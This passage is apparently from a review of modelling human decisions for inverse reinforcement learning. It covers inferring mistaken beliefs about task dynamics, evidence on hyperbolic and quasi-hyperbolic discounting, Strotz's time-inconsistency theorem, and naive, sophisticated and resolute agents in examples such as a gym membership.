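
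In Wu and colleagues' simulated test, food appears and disappears in two closed boxes, and each box's colour hints at whether it contains food. At the first box, food appears with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappears with a probability of 0.05, but the agent believes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. It therefore expects an empty box to refill after 5 steps on average instead of nearly 7, and food to last 10 steps instead of 20. This gives the agent reason to check the box too soon, and an observer who assumed its beliefs were correct might conclude that it hardly minds walking. The method alternates between estimating the agent's changing beliefs about the boxes and adjusting the parameters to explain its actions. It recovered both the mistaken probabilities and the agent's penalties for walking and opening a box.

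Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. In their task, a firefly blinks briefly and the agent must travel to where it was, judging its progress only from the visual flow of the ground. They trained one neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then searched for the combination that best explained the agent's movements. With 500 recorded trips, the estimates closely matched the true values.

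These methods appear to manage what the rival method on the grid did badly by assuming the form of the task, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate. Both papers also tested their methods on simulated agents that fitted those assumptions, but a real animal might not fit them.

### Professional tennis

Sport offers real decisions with a goal that researchers can reasonably take as known. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied where leading professionals serve: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They gave the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The server's relevant beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in and, if it does, how likely the server is to win the point. Rawat and Rust explain that these beliefs can be identified because the reward is known and the form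 of the beliefs is restricted.

A tennis server who mixes directions optimally should be equally likely to win the point with each one, since otherwise the server could win more often by using the best direction more. Anderson and colleagues tested this equality one point at a time and rejected it for nine of ten pairings of elite men on hard courts. They then calculated how often the servers would win their service games if they always chose the best direction and the receiver did not adapt.

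| Server and receiver | As they actually serve | Best serve for winning the point | Best serve for winning the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 86% | 87% |

The gains are large partly because small advantages accumulate. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games instead of 50. The last two columns are almost the same, so a server who thinks only about the current point loses very little. This short-sightedness cannot explain the shortfall, which Anderson and colleagues attribute mainly to false beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses.

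One study estimated what tennis players believe about their serves by finding the beliefs that would make the observed serves nearly the best choice. The estimates depend on how far ahead the model assumes the server plans. If it assumes that Nadal plans for the whole game when he serves to Federer, the fitted beliefs imply that he wins 64 per cent of his service games, when he actually wins 79 per cent. The model can explain his serves only by making him this pessimistic. A model in which he plans only for the current point fits better and implies a realistic 81 per cent. By a standard measure of fit, planning for the point was the best of these models in four of the ten pairings, planning for the single serve in three and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a plain statistical description of the serves did better than any of them.

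Estimated beliefs can thus absorb a mistake in the rest of the model, as a fitted reward does. If an analyst chooses beliefs to make the serves look sensible, the serves can look sensible even when the rest of the model is wrong. But the same beliefs also had to fit the results of the points, which limited the choice of beliefs and let the researchers reject most of the models with whole-game planning.

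A reviewer objected that players know things the researchers do not, such as their own fatigue. Anderson and colleagues replied that their alternative strategies win more often on average even without this information. They also caution that receivers would eventually adapt to a new pattern of serving, and that only a field experiment could confirm the gains. They do not explain why players with so much at stake would keep false beliefs.

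The reviewer's objection applies beyond tennis, because a researcher must know the truth to call a belief false. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) gives the example of an observer who knows nothing of the postal service and watches someone post a letter. Guessing at the person's hidden beliefs will not help, because it is the observer who lacks a fact about the world. The paper suggests that observers treat such a failure to explain an action as a cue to look for unknown dynamics, which they must then test by acting in the world. A method that assumes the observer's dynamics are correct would record the person posting the letter as mistaken.

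### Overconfidence and wishful thinking

Several biases that psychologists describe are errors about transition probabilities. An overconfident driver, for example, overestimates the chance that overtaking will go smoothly. In the illusion of control, people overestimate their influence over random events.

Chan and colleagues' power formula for the illusion of control captures only some of these errors. With n = 2, someone whose action succeeds 70 per cent of the time overestimates its success rate as 84 per cent, but someone whose action succeeds 30 per cent of the time underestimates it as 16 per cent. The formula therefore does not fit a gambler who thinks that blowing on the dice makes an unlikely win more likely.

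Their formula for optimism comes closer to describing that gambler. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so good outcomes seem more likely if ω is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the bedtime example with ω = 0.3, the person believes the chance of waking rested after watching an episode is 0.56, when it is actually 0.2. Watching the episode then scores 9.61 and going to bed scores 8.88, so the person stays up.

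On the night before a day with only the easy task, rest makes no difference to the reward, and the same person correctly puts the chance at 0.2. An optimist's beliefs therefore change with what they want. This is a problem for inverse soft Q-learning, which combines data from several tasks and assumes that the person has the same beliefs in all of them.

### How far false beliefs can explain behaviour

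When the reward is known, there is some behaviour that false beliefs cannot explain. In the bedtime example, the morning adds between 3.6 (certain to wake tired) and 9 (certain to wake rested) to the value of either choice, depending on what the person believes about sleep. Suppose now that the episode is worth 6 instead of 3. Its total value is then at least 9.6, while bed is worth at most 9. With α = 1, the person would go to bed on no more than 35 nights in 100, whatever they believed about sleep. If they go to bed on most nights, something else must explain it. The same observation could not rule out a fitted reward, which can reproduce any frequency.

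Reddy and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that false beliefs are the main cause of poor choices. Their results make this plausible for people learning to control an unfamiliar machine, and the tennis study suggests that experts can have harmful false beliefs too. These findings support Coletta and colleagues' statement that subrational behaviour can come from incorrect beliefs about dynamics, but they do not rule out other causes, such as loss aversion and impatience. A smoker who knows the risks, wants to quit and lights a cigarette anyway may have no false belief to correct.

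## Myopia and the shape of human discounting

Someone who smokes despite knowing the risks may be giving too little weight to the future. Researchers call this myopia and model it in different ways. Chan and colleagues limit how far ahead the person looks. *Limited or Biased* (Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) simulates a stock market and makes some investors "myopic" by changing how they discount, which leads them to follow short-term price trends. All the versions favour the near future, but they differ in whether a person will stick to a choice as time passes.

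### Four discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a person now puts on a reward t steps away. Four versions are common:

- Exponential: d(t) = γᵗ
- Cut-off horizon: d(t) = 1 for t < h, and 0 from then on
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)
- Quasi-hyperbolic: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδᵗ for every later t

In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, δ discounts rewards by delay as γ does, and β further discounts every reward that is not immediate. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) note in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that myopia increases with a smaller γ in exponential discounting or a larger k in hyperbolic discounting.

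| Discount function | Now | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Cut-off horizon, h = 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.370 | 0.366 |

The exponential and hyperbolic weights in the table are similar after a month but decline differently. The exponential discounter reduces the weight by 10 per cent for each extra day of delay, while the hyperbolic discounter reduces it by 50 per cent for the first day and only 3 per cent for the thirty-first.

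A low γ is therefore a consistent kind of impatience. Cheung (2024) contrasts an exponential discounter who always takes a smaller, sooner reward with one who always waits for a larger, later one. Neither changes their mind merely because time has passed. A standard MDP can represent both with a different γ for each, as in the bedtime example, where the person stayed up once γ fell to 0.5.

### A preference reversal

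Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day and can have 100 dollars today or 120 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 120 is worth 120/2 = 60 to them now, so they take the 100. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the 100 dollars are worth 100/31 = 3.23 now and the 120 dollars are worth 120/32 = 3.75, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. But if they can choose again after 30 days, they will take the 100.

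An exponential discounter cannot prefer both 100 today to 120 tomorrow and 120 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. The first preference requires 120γ < 100, so the daily discount factor γ must be below 0.833. The second requires 120γ³¹ > 100γ³⁰, and dividing both sides by γ³⁰ shows that γ must be above 0.833. Changing how much the person values the two sums does not remove the contradiction, because the same two values appear in both comparisons.

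The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the table also reverses their preference, but later than the hyperbolic discounter. They value 100 dollars in 30 days at 37.0 and 120 dollars in 31 days at 43.9, and they still prefer the 120 dollars when the smaller payment is a day away. They switch to the 100 dollars on the day it is due, when the penalty β no longer applies to it. The hyperbolic discounter is indifferent four days before the smaller payment, when each payment is worth 20, and prefers the 100 dollars from then on.

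A cut-off horizon can also cause a reversal, but in the opposite direction. With h = 7, a person choosing between 100 dollars in six days and 120 in seven prefers the 100, because the larger payment falls outside the horizon. A day later both payments fall within it, and the person prefers the 120. No cut-off produces the human pattern, because a horizon long enough to include 120 dollars in 31 days also includes 120 dollars tomorrow.

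### The early evidence

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need to receive later for it to be as attractive as 15 dollars now. Frederick, Loewenstein and O’Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, report median answers of 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. These imply average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. An exponential discounter's answers would have implied the same rate for all three delays.

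The answers do not fit a simple hyperbola well either, because each implies a different k. Valuing 20 dollars in a month at 15 now implies a k of 0.33 per month, while the one-year answer implies 0.19 and the ten-year answer 0.05. A curve with a second parameter, such as the one George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed in 1992, can fit such data more closely.

The formula 1/(1 + kt) comes from Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987. Joel Myerson and Leonard Green (1995) were among several teams who found that a hyperbola fitted people's choices better than an exponential. Other researchers observed preference reversals directly, in pigeons as well as people. Frederick and colleagues' typical human example is someone who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. A hyperbola produces this reversal only if k is above 0.1 per day, about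 nine times the value implied by Thaler's one-month answer.

Most of these experiments asked people about the near and distant choices in the same session. As Frederick and colleagues point out, the answers do not show that people who plan to wait for the 110 dollars would take the 100 when the day came. That inference holds only if people discount the same way on both dates.

Frederick and colleagues also compared discount rates across studies. Studies with longer delays found lower rates, but this pattern disappeared when studies with delays of a year or less were excluded, leaving a correlation of −0.0026 between the delay and the discount factor. This result fits a quasi-hyperbolic curve, which is steep at first and then exponential, better than a hyperbola, which keeps getting flatter, although the studies also differed in many ways other than delay.

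### The magnitude effect

People also discount small rewards more steeply than large ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. The implied annual rates, continuously compounded, are 139, 34 and 29 per cent. Neither a single γ nor a single k can give three different rates for the same delay.

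A reward function can represent this pattern, unlike a preference reversal. Suppose the person discounts at γ = 0.9 per year but does not value money in proportion to its amount. All three answers follow if 60 dollars are worth 11 per cent more to them than 15, 350 dollars 11 per cent more than 250, and 4,000 dollars 11 per cent more than 3,000. An analyst who assumes that 60 dollars are worth four times as much as 15 will wrongly conclude that the person is extremely impatient.

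The same assumption affects estimates of the discount curve. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, explain that before 2008 researchers typically treated value as proportional to money, which biases their estimates if each extra dollar matters less than the last. In Thaler's questions about delay, people also asked for larger sums when the delay was longer, so the discount rates may have fallen partly because the sums grew.

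### Explaining the data without a hyperbola

Evidence that humans do not discount at a constant rate is not necessarily evidence that they discount hyperbolically, or that they follow any discount function. Reinforcement learning researchers nevertheless often treat the shape of human discounting as settled. Moore and colleagues write that behavioural science has "overwhelmingly found" that humans discount hyperbolically. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) is more cautious, describing a hyperbola as often the better fit.

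Daniel Read (2001) noticed that in studies like Thaler's, a longer delay from today also means a longer interval between the two payments. He measured discounting over 24 months and separately over the three eight-month periods that make it up. People discounted more in total when he asked about the shorter periods, a pattern called subadditive discounting. For example, someone might accept 20 per cent less to avoid each eight-month wait, which compounds to a weight of 0.51 over two years, yet give a weight of 0.6 when asked about the two years directly. No discount function allows this, because the weights for consecutive periods must multiply to the weight for the whole. The rates for the three eight-month periods were also about equal, so Read found no sign that impatience declines with delay.

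Subadditivity can explain why Thaler's rates fell as the delay grew. It does not explain a preference reversal between 100 and 120 dollars, because the two amounts are one day apart in both choices. Frederick and colleagues add that a hyperbola may still be a useful summary, since most real decisions compare the present with some later date.

Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, argues that people often compare amounts and dates separately instead of weighing time against money. In his account, a person first looks for an option that is both larger and sooner, and takes it if there is one. Otherwise, they look for a dimension on which the options are similar and decide by the other. Today and tomorrow seem different, but 30 and 31 days seem much the same, so in the distant choice the person takes the larger sum. This predicts the usual preference reversal without a discount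 function.

Rubinstein tested the account with choices where it disagrees with every discount function whose rate declines or stays constant. In one experiment, 456 students each answered one of two questions:

| Choice | Took the earlier payment |
|---|---|
| $467.00 on 17 June 2004, or $607.07 a year later | 45% |
| $467.00 on 16 June 2005, or $467.39 a day later | 54% |

The first question offered students $140.07 for waiting a year, and the second offered 39 cents for waiting a day in 2005. If people are at least as impatient about earlier days, anyone who refuses the second offer should also refuse 39 cents a day for an earlier year, which comes to $142.35, and so should refuse the first offer too. At least as many students should therefore have taken the earlier payment in the first question as in the second, but fewer did. Rubinstein's explanation is that the amounts in the second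 question, $467.00 and $467.39, look alike, so people decide by the date.

Random noise could also explain much of this result, because 39 cents matters so little that a Boltzmann-rational student would choose almost at random. Another of Rubinstein's experiments is harder to dismiss as noise. He asked Princeton students to choose between $997 on 1 November and $1,000 on 1 December, and 54 per cent took the earlier payment. He also offered a choice between four payments of $1,000 and four of $997 that each came a month earlier. The last pair of payments matched the single choice and the other three pairs were nearer, so a hyperbolic discounter who would give up $3 to be paid in November should also prefer the earlier schedule. Only 34 per cent chose it. Among the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the earlier single payment but the later schedule, which hyperbolic discounting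 rules out, and 6 did the reverse.

These experiments show that wording and presentation can affect choices more than any fixed discount curve does. They do not rule out that people treat the present differently from later dates, and Rubinstein agrees that hyperbolic discounting captures this difference.

### Money, effort and food

In the 2000s and 2010s, experimenters who controlled more carefully for trust and the inconvenience of collecting payments found little or no present bias (a β below 1) for money. One possible reason is that receiving a payment is separate from the pleasure of spending it. A person who can borrow cheaply should accept a well-paid delay even if they are desperate to spend today, because they can borrow now and repay when the money arrives.

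*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) studied choices about work, which participants could not borrow or save as they could money. The seven-week experiment recruited 102 people at Berkeley for two dull jobs, transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in the game Tetris. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again. The exchange rate varied, so putting off one task meant doing between half a task and one and a half tasks later. The researchers then carried out one of each participant's decisions, so participants had a reason to take every decision seriously. Everyone who finished received the same 100 dollars at the end, so the choices concerned only when to work.

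Participants assigned about 9 per cent more work to the earlier date when deciding a week ahead than when deciding on the day. The same people showed almost no present bias in a parallel test with cash. The researchers asked the same question twice, a week apart, and so observed people changing their plans, which most earlier studies had not done.

Participants could also choose to make their earlier plan more likely to count, and 59 per cent did when this was free. Those whose choices had shown present bias were the ones who wanted to commit, which suggests that they saw their later choices as a problem and had not merely learned something new about the work. In another effort experiment, however, Gibson rejected the hypothesis that present bias was the only source of inconsistency between plans and later choices, and found results consistent with optimism, which is an error of belief.

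*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates of β from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is broader, covering 86 studies and more than one experimental method. Its estimate of β for money is 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for researchers' tendency to report stronger effects. For other rewards the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards people consume, such as food.

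These averages imply much less impatience than the example with k = 1. If δ is close to 1 over a single day, someone with β = 0.938 takes 100 dollars today only if tomorrow's offer is below about 107, so they would wait for 120. With β = 0.750, the threshold is about 133, so a person who discounts food this way would take 100 grams of chocolate today over 120 tomorrow, if its value to them is proportional to its weight.

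Present bias can also be strong for money. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) reports strong present bias for both money and food among 697 Chinese high-school students from low-income families. The two biases were moderately correlated across students, and choices about money predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment better than choices about food did.

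Experiments on effort may also underestimate present bias. Usually, participants who choose to work less today know that the researchers may carry out a different choice instead. In Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the work and again immediately before it. Their present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect.

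### Differences between people

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. In the American version, participants chose between 500 dollars now and 550 in a year, and the later sum then rose or fell depending on their answer. Other countries used amounts that were similar relative to local incomes. Further questions tested for five patterns that a constant discount rate cannot explain, at least if value is proportional to money. For example, someone showed present bias if they preferred 500 dollars now to 550 in a year, but preferred 550 dollars in two years to 500 in one year.

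Every pattern appeared in every country, and 54 per cent of participants showed at least one. The most common pattern was discounting gains more than losses, which 40.1 per cent of participants did. Only 13.8 per cent showed the magnitude effect, and 10.7 per cent showed subadditivity, for which the test was stricter. Present bias was more common than the magnitude effect but less common than the gain–loss difference, so most participants did not show it.

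The choices were hypothetical, but this may matter less than it seems, since Cheung and colleagues (2021) found similar estimates of β for real and hypothetical choices. The shortest delay was a year, which is a more serious limitation for studying myopia because the questions could not detect a bias that affects only the next few days. People who always took the immediate money also showed no inconsistency, however impatient they were.

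The researchers also scored overall impatience from 0 to 19. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained no more than 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Within Japan, the standard deviation was 3.9.

Differences of this kind have large effects in a discounting model. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is one day if k = 1 and 100 days if k = 0.01. The person with k = 0.01 values 120 dollars tomorrow at 118.8 and waits for it, so the same formula predicts a reversal for the person with k = 1 but not for this one. Estimates of β also vary around their average. Of the 68 estimates for money that Cheung and colleagues had collected by 2021, 57 per cent showed present bias, 36 per cent showed no significant bias, and 7 per cent showed future bias.

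## What non-exponential discounting does to a decision process

The Bellman equation sums up everything after the next step in one number, V(s′), which is not enough with any discount function other than γᵗ. With such a function, the best policy also becomes unclear, because the person's ranking of plans can change along the way.

### Where the Bellman equation breaks

Suppose a person at a junction can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait one step for a reward of 2. With the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), both options are worth 1 at the junction. One step earlier, taking the 1 is worth 1/2 and waiting for the 2 is worth 2/3. The Bellman equation multiplies the value at the junction by γ to get the value one step earlier, but no single γ turns 1 into both 1/2 and 2/3.

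More generally, a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has these values on arrival and one step earlier:

On arrival: d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

One step earlier: d(1)r₀ + d(2)r₁ + d(3)r₂ + …

The two sums are proportional for every stream only if each weight is the same fraction of the weight before it. That fraction is always γ for the weights γᵗ, but for 1/(1 + t) it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on.

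A planner can get round part of the problem by storing more numbers. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use values Vⁿ(s) that start discounting n steps late. For a given policy these obey a recursion of their own:

Vⁿ(s) = the average of d(n) × r + Vⁿ⁺¹(s′)

This gives a policy's value from any number of steps away, but it does not determine which policy the person will follow. The actions that look best from n steps away may not look best when the person has to choose.

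### Strotz's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on a reward depends on how far in the future it is, people who keep reconsidering a plan will in general stick to it only when their discount rate is constant. Otherwise, they may change the plan even if nothing unexpected happens.

Only exponential discounting keeps a person's preferences between dated rewards consistent as time passes. Suppose a person weights a reward at delay t by d(t). They are then indifferent between 1 at delay t and d(t)/d(t + 1) at delay t + 1. After t steps, the choice is between 1 now and the larger amount one step later, and the person is still indifferent only if d(0)/d(1) equals d(t)/d(t + 1). For this to hold at every t, each weight must be the same fraction of the one before, so d(t) = γᵗ. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 must have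 the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956.

The theorem does not apply to weights that depend on the calendar date. Strotz might value champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason does not get stronger as the day approaches. An ordinary reward function can represent this preference if the state includes the date. The theorem also does not imply that everyone with a non-exponential discount function will change their plans. A reversal also requires a choice on which the person's earlier and later rankings differ, and some decision processes contain no such choice.

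Hyperbolic discounting can also give infinite values in processes that never end. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which takes 12,367 steps to reach 10 and grows without limit. The total is also infinite for every other positive k in 1/(1 + kt). A reward of 2 at every step has infinite value too, so it can't be ranked above a reward of 1 by comparing their values. Skalse and Abate therefore mostly study episodic processes, which end within a fixed number of steps. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting avoids this problem as long as δ is below 1.

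### A gym membership

In Skalse and Abate's main example, a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. A member can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. Someone who exercises enjoys a benefit of 30 one step later. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the possible plans have these values at the start:

Buy, exercise and enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Buy and go home: −1

Go home: 0

After the purchase, the values are:

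Exercise and enjoy: −16 + 30/2 = −1

Go home: 0

At the start, the best plan is to buy a membership and exercise, but once someone is a member, they prefer to go home. By then, the weight on the effort of exercising has doubled from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy and go home. A member exercises if 30γ is more than 16, which requires γ above 0.53. Buying is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.59, and anyone that patient also exercises.

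A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour depends on how they deal with their changing preferences:

- A **resolute** agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A **naive** agent finds the best plan at each step and takes its first action, wrongly assuming that it will carry out the rest. It buys the membership and goes home, which has the lowest value of the three plans as judged at the start.
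- A **sophisticated** agent predicts its later choices correctly. It knows that it would not exercise, so it does not buy.

The naive and sophisticated agents both value an action as

Q(s, a) = the average of r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

A naive agent predicts the later rewards r₁, r₂ and so on from the policy that looks best now, while a sophisticated agent predicts them from the policy it will actually follow. With exponential discounting these policies are the same, and Skalse and Abate proved that resolute, naive and sophisticated agents then all behave like an ordinary optimal agent.

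Strotz thought that a person who foresees the conflict should either restrict their future options or choose the best plan they will actually follow. He called the second strategy consistent planning, which is what a sophisticated agent does. He did not consider it rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best. Skalse and Abate do not try to settle which agent most resembles a real person. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, participants put off work when the day came, unlike a resolute agent, and many chose to commit to their earlier plan, unlike a fully naive agent.

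### Which policies exist

Skalse and Abate proved that every episodic process has at least one deterministic policy of each type (resolute, naive and sophisticated). Naive and sophisticated agents always have one that depends only on the current state, because they restart their discounting in each state.

A resolute agent may also need to know how much time has passed. Suppose it can take a reward of 2 immediately or a reward of 3 one step later. If it starts at this choice, the rewards are worth 2 and 3/2, so it takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it plans to wait for the 3 and then does so. The state is the same in both cases but the action is different, so no stationary policy is resolute in a process that allows both starting points.

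A sophisticated agent's values may not be unique. In the junction example, a person can take 1 or wait one step for 2. Suppose they can also stop one step before the junction and take 1/2. They are indifferent at the junction, so a sophisticated agent could make either choice there. One step earlier, going on is worth 1/2, the same as stopping, if they will take the 1, but 2/3 if they will wait for the 2. Under exponential discounting, two options that tie at the junction would also tie one step earlier, so how the person broke the tie would not matter.

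Mixing sophisticated policies can also produce a policy that is not sophisticated. One policy stops, but would take the 1 if it reached the junction. Another goes on and waits for the 2. If an agent mixes them evenly at each choice, going on is worth 7/12 and stopping is worth only 1/2, yet the agent still stops half the time. Skalse and Abate adopt the convention that the agent chooses evenly among tied options, so that each action has a single value.

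Randomness can be unavoidable if a process has no fixed maximum length. In another of their examples, an agent can take a treat worth 1 or start a long wait for a reward of 100, which is worth 3.3 to it now. After the treat, it has a 99 per cent chance of facing the same choice again two steps later. If it expects to take the treat every time, taking it now is worth only 3.0 in total, so it would rather start the wait. If it expects to start the wait next time, taking the treat first is worth about 4.1 in total, so it takes the treat. Neither choice is right if the agent always makes it, so a sophisticated agent that treats every visit alike must randomise, taking the treat about 99 times in 100.

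### Closing the gym

A fitted reward can reproduce the naive agent's behaviour at the gym, for example by giving 1 for buying a membership, 1 for going home afterwards and 0 for everything else.

Now suppose the gym closes but memberships stay on sale, and everyone knows this. The naive agent compares −1 for buying with 0 for going home, and no longer buys. When the gym was open, the agent bought a membership because it expected to use the gym, although it never did.

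No standard agent can match this change. Take any reward function that stays the same when the gym closes, and any constant γ, and suppose that the agent buys and goes home while the gym is open. Going home is then its best action as a member, so

V(member) = Q(member, home)

Closing the gym removes the option of exercising. It does not affect the value of going home, so V(member) stays the same. The value of buying is

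Q(start, buy) = r(buy) + γV(member)

This and the value of going home without buying also stay the same. Before the gym closed, buying was at least as good as going home, so it still is. An agent that was indifferent between the two might switch, but its reward would give it no reason to.

Adding the date or the agent's history to the state does not help, because both are the same at the moment of purchase whether or not the gym is open. An analyst could fit a new reward, but only after seeing how people responded to the closure.

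Random noise makes little difference. If the agent uses the soft values of the economic model, with noise of scale σ, the value of being a member is

V(member) = Q(member, home) − σ log π(home)

where π(home) is the share of members who go home. When the gym closes, going home is the only option left and V(member) falls to Q(member, home), a drop of −σ log π(home). This multiplies the odds of buying by π(home) raised to the power γ. If 95 per cent of members go home, the odds of buying therefore fall by no more than 5 per cent, whatever the reward, the noise or γ. Under plain Boltzmann rationality they do not fall at all, because V(member) is the value of the best action and the best action is still available.

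Applying the softmax to the naive agent's values gives a noisy naive agent to compare. With α = 3, which means σ = 1/3:

| Agent | Buys, gym open | Members who go home | Buys, gym closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy naive agent | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Standard agent with a fitted reward | 95.3% | 95.3% | At least 95.0% |

Coletta and colleagues state that a proxy reward does not handle non-exponential discounting. More precisely, an ordinary reward that fits the behaviour cannot also predict what happens when an option the person rarely takes disappears.

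The test does not prove that non-exponential discounting is the cause. Someone who discounts at a constant rate but wrongly expects to have plenty of energy after work would also buy a membership, go home, and stop buying when the gym closed. The naive agent also has a false belief, about what it will do later. An analyst who saw the change in sales could reject the fitted reward but would need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

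### Paying for fewer options

A sophisticated agent departs from the standard model in a different way. It refuses an ordinary membership because it knows it would go home instead of exercising. If the membership obliged it to exercise, it would buy, because the plan would be worth 1 at the start. It would pay up to 2 for this binding membership but nothing for one that left it free to go home.

For a standard agent, removing an option can never raise the value of a state. A standard agent that refuses the flexible membership would therefore also refuse the binding one at the same price.

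| Agent | Gym open | Gym closed | Membership obliges them to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises | Does not buy | Buys, exercises |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | Does not buy | Buys, exercises |
| Sophisticated | Does not buy | Does not buy | Buys, exercises |

Strotz saw signs of this demand for commitment in everyday life. People saved through Christmas clubs despite the low returns, and he chose to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. He thought people did not commit themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also value keeping their options open. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, cite studies in which shoppers bought tempting goods in small quantities despite discounts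 for larger ones, and in which many students chose to set themselves deadlines.

Having fewer options can also help people who do not realise they need help. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a naive student with β = 1/2 and no other discounting, who must complete two projects in a three-week course. Each week requires effort of 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16 on the same scale, but she always counts it as 8 because it lies in the future.

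In week 1 she does nothing, planning to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In week 2, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both to the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3 the two projects take 9, which is more than 8, so she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, she does one then and one in week 3, and passes.

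### Rewards that depend on the menu

The proof about the gym assumed that the reward for buying stays the same when the gym closes. A defender of reward functions could drop that assumption and let the reward depend on which options will be available later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) develops a theory of this kind, in which people have preferences over menus, the sets of options from which they will choose later.

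In their example, someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. This person prefers a vegetarian dish but knows they will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. A standard agent judges a menu by its best option, so adding the hamburger would make no difference. A person who expects temptation may prefer a restaurant that does not serve hamburgers.

Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption, set betweenness, is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this implies that the value of a menu is

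U(A) = the largest u(x) + v(x) in A − the largest v(y) in A

Here u measures how good an option is without temptation, and v how tempting it is. At lunchtime the person picks the option with the largest u + v. If they resist the most tempting option, the difference in v between it and their choice is the cost of self-control. For example, let u be 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish:

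| Menu | Hamburger's v is 0 | Hamburger's v is 2 | Hamburger's v is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hamburger only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 5, eats vegetarian | 3, eats vegetarian | 2, eats hamburger |

In the middle column, removing the hamburger raises the value of the menu even though the person would not have eaten it. Neither a standard agent nor a sophisticated one gains anything from removing an option it would not take.

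The theory can also reproduce the sophisticated agent: when temptation is strong enough, the person always gives in and plans accordingly. Gul and Pesendorfer show that in finite problems without chance events, their model can generate all the behaviour of Strotz's consistent planners. The model also restores a form of the Bellman equation, with a unique value for each decision problem, even one that never ends. Modelling a sophisticated person as a series of selves playing a game against each other typically gives many possible outcomes in problems that never end.

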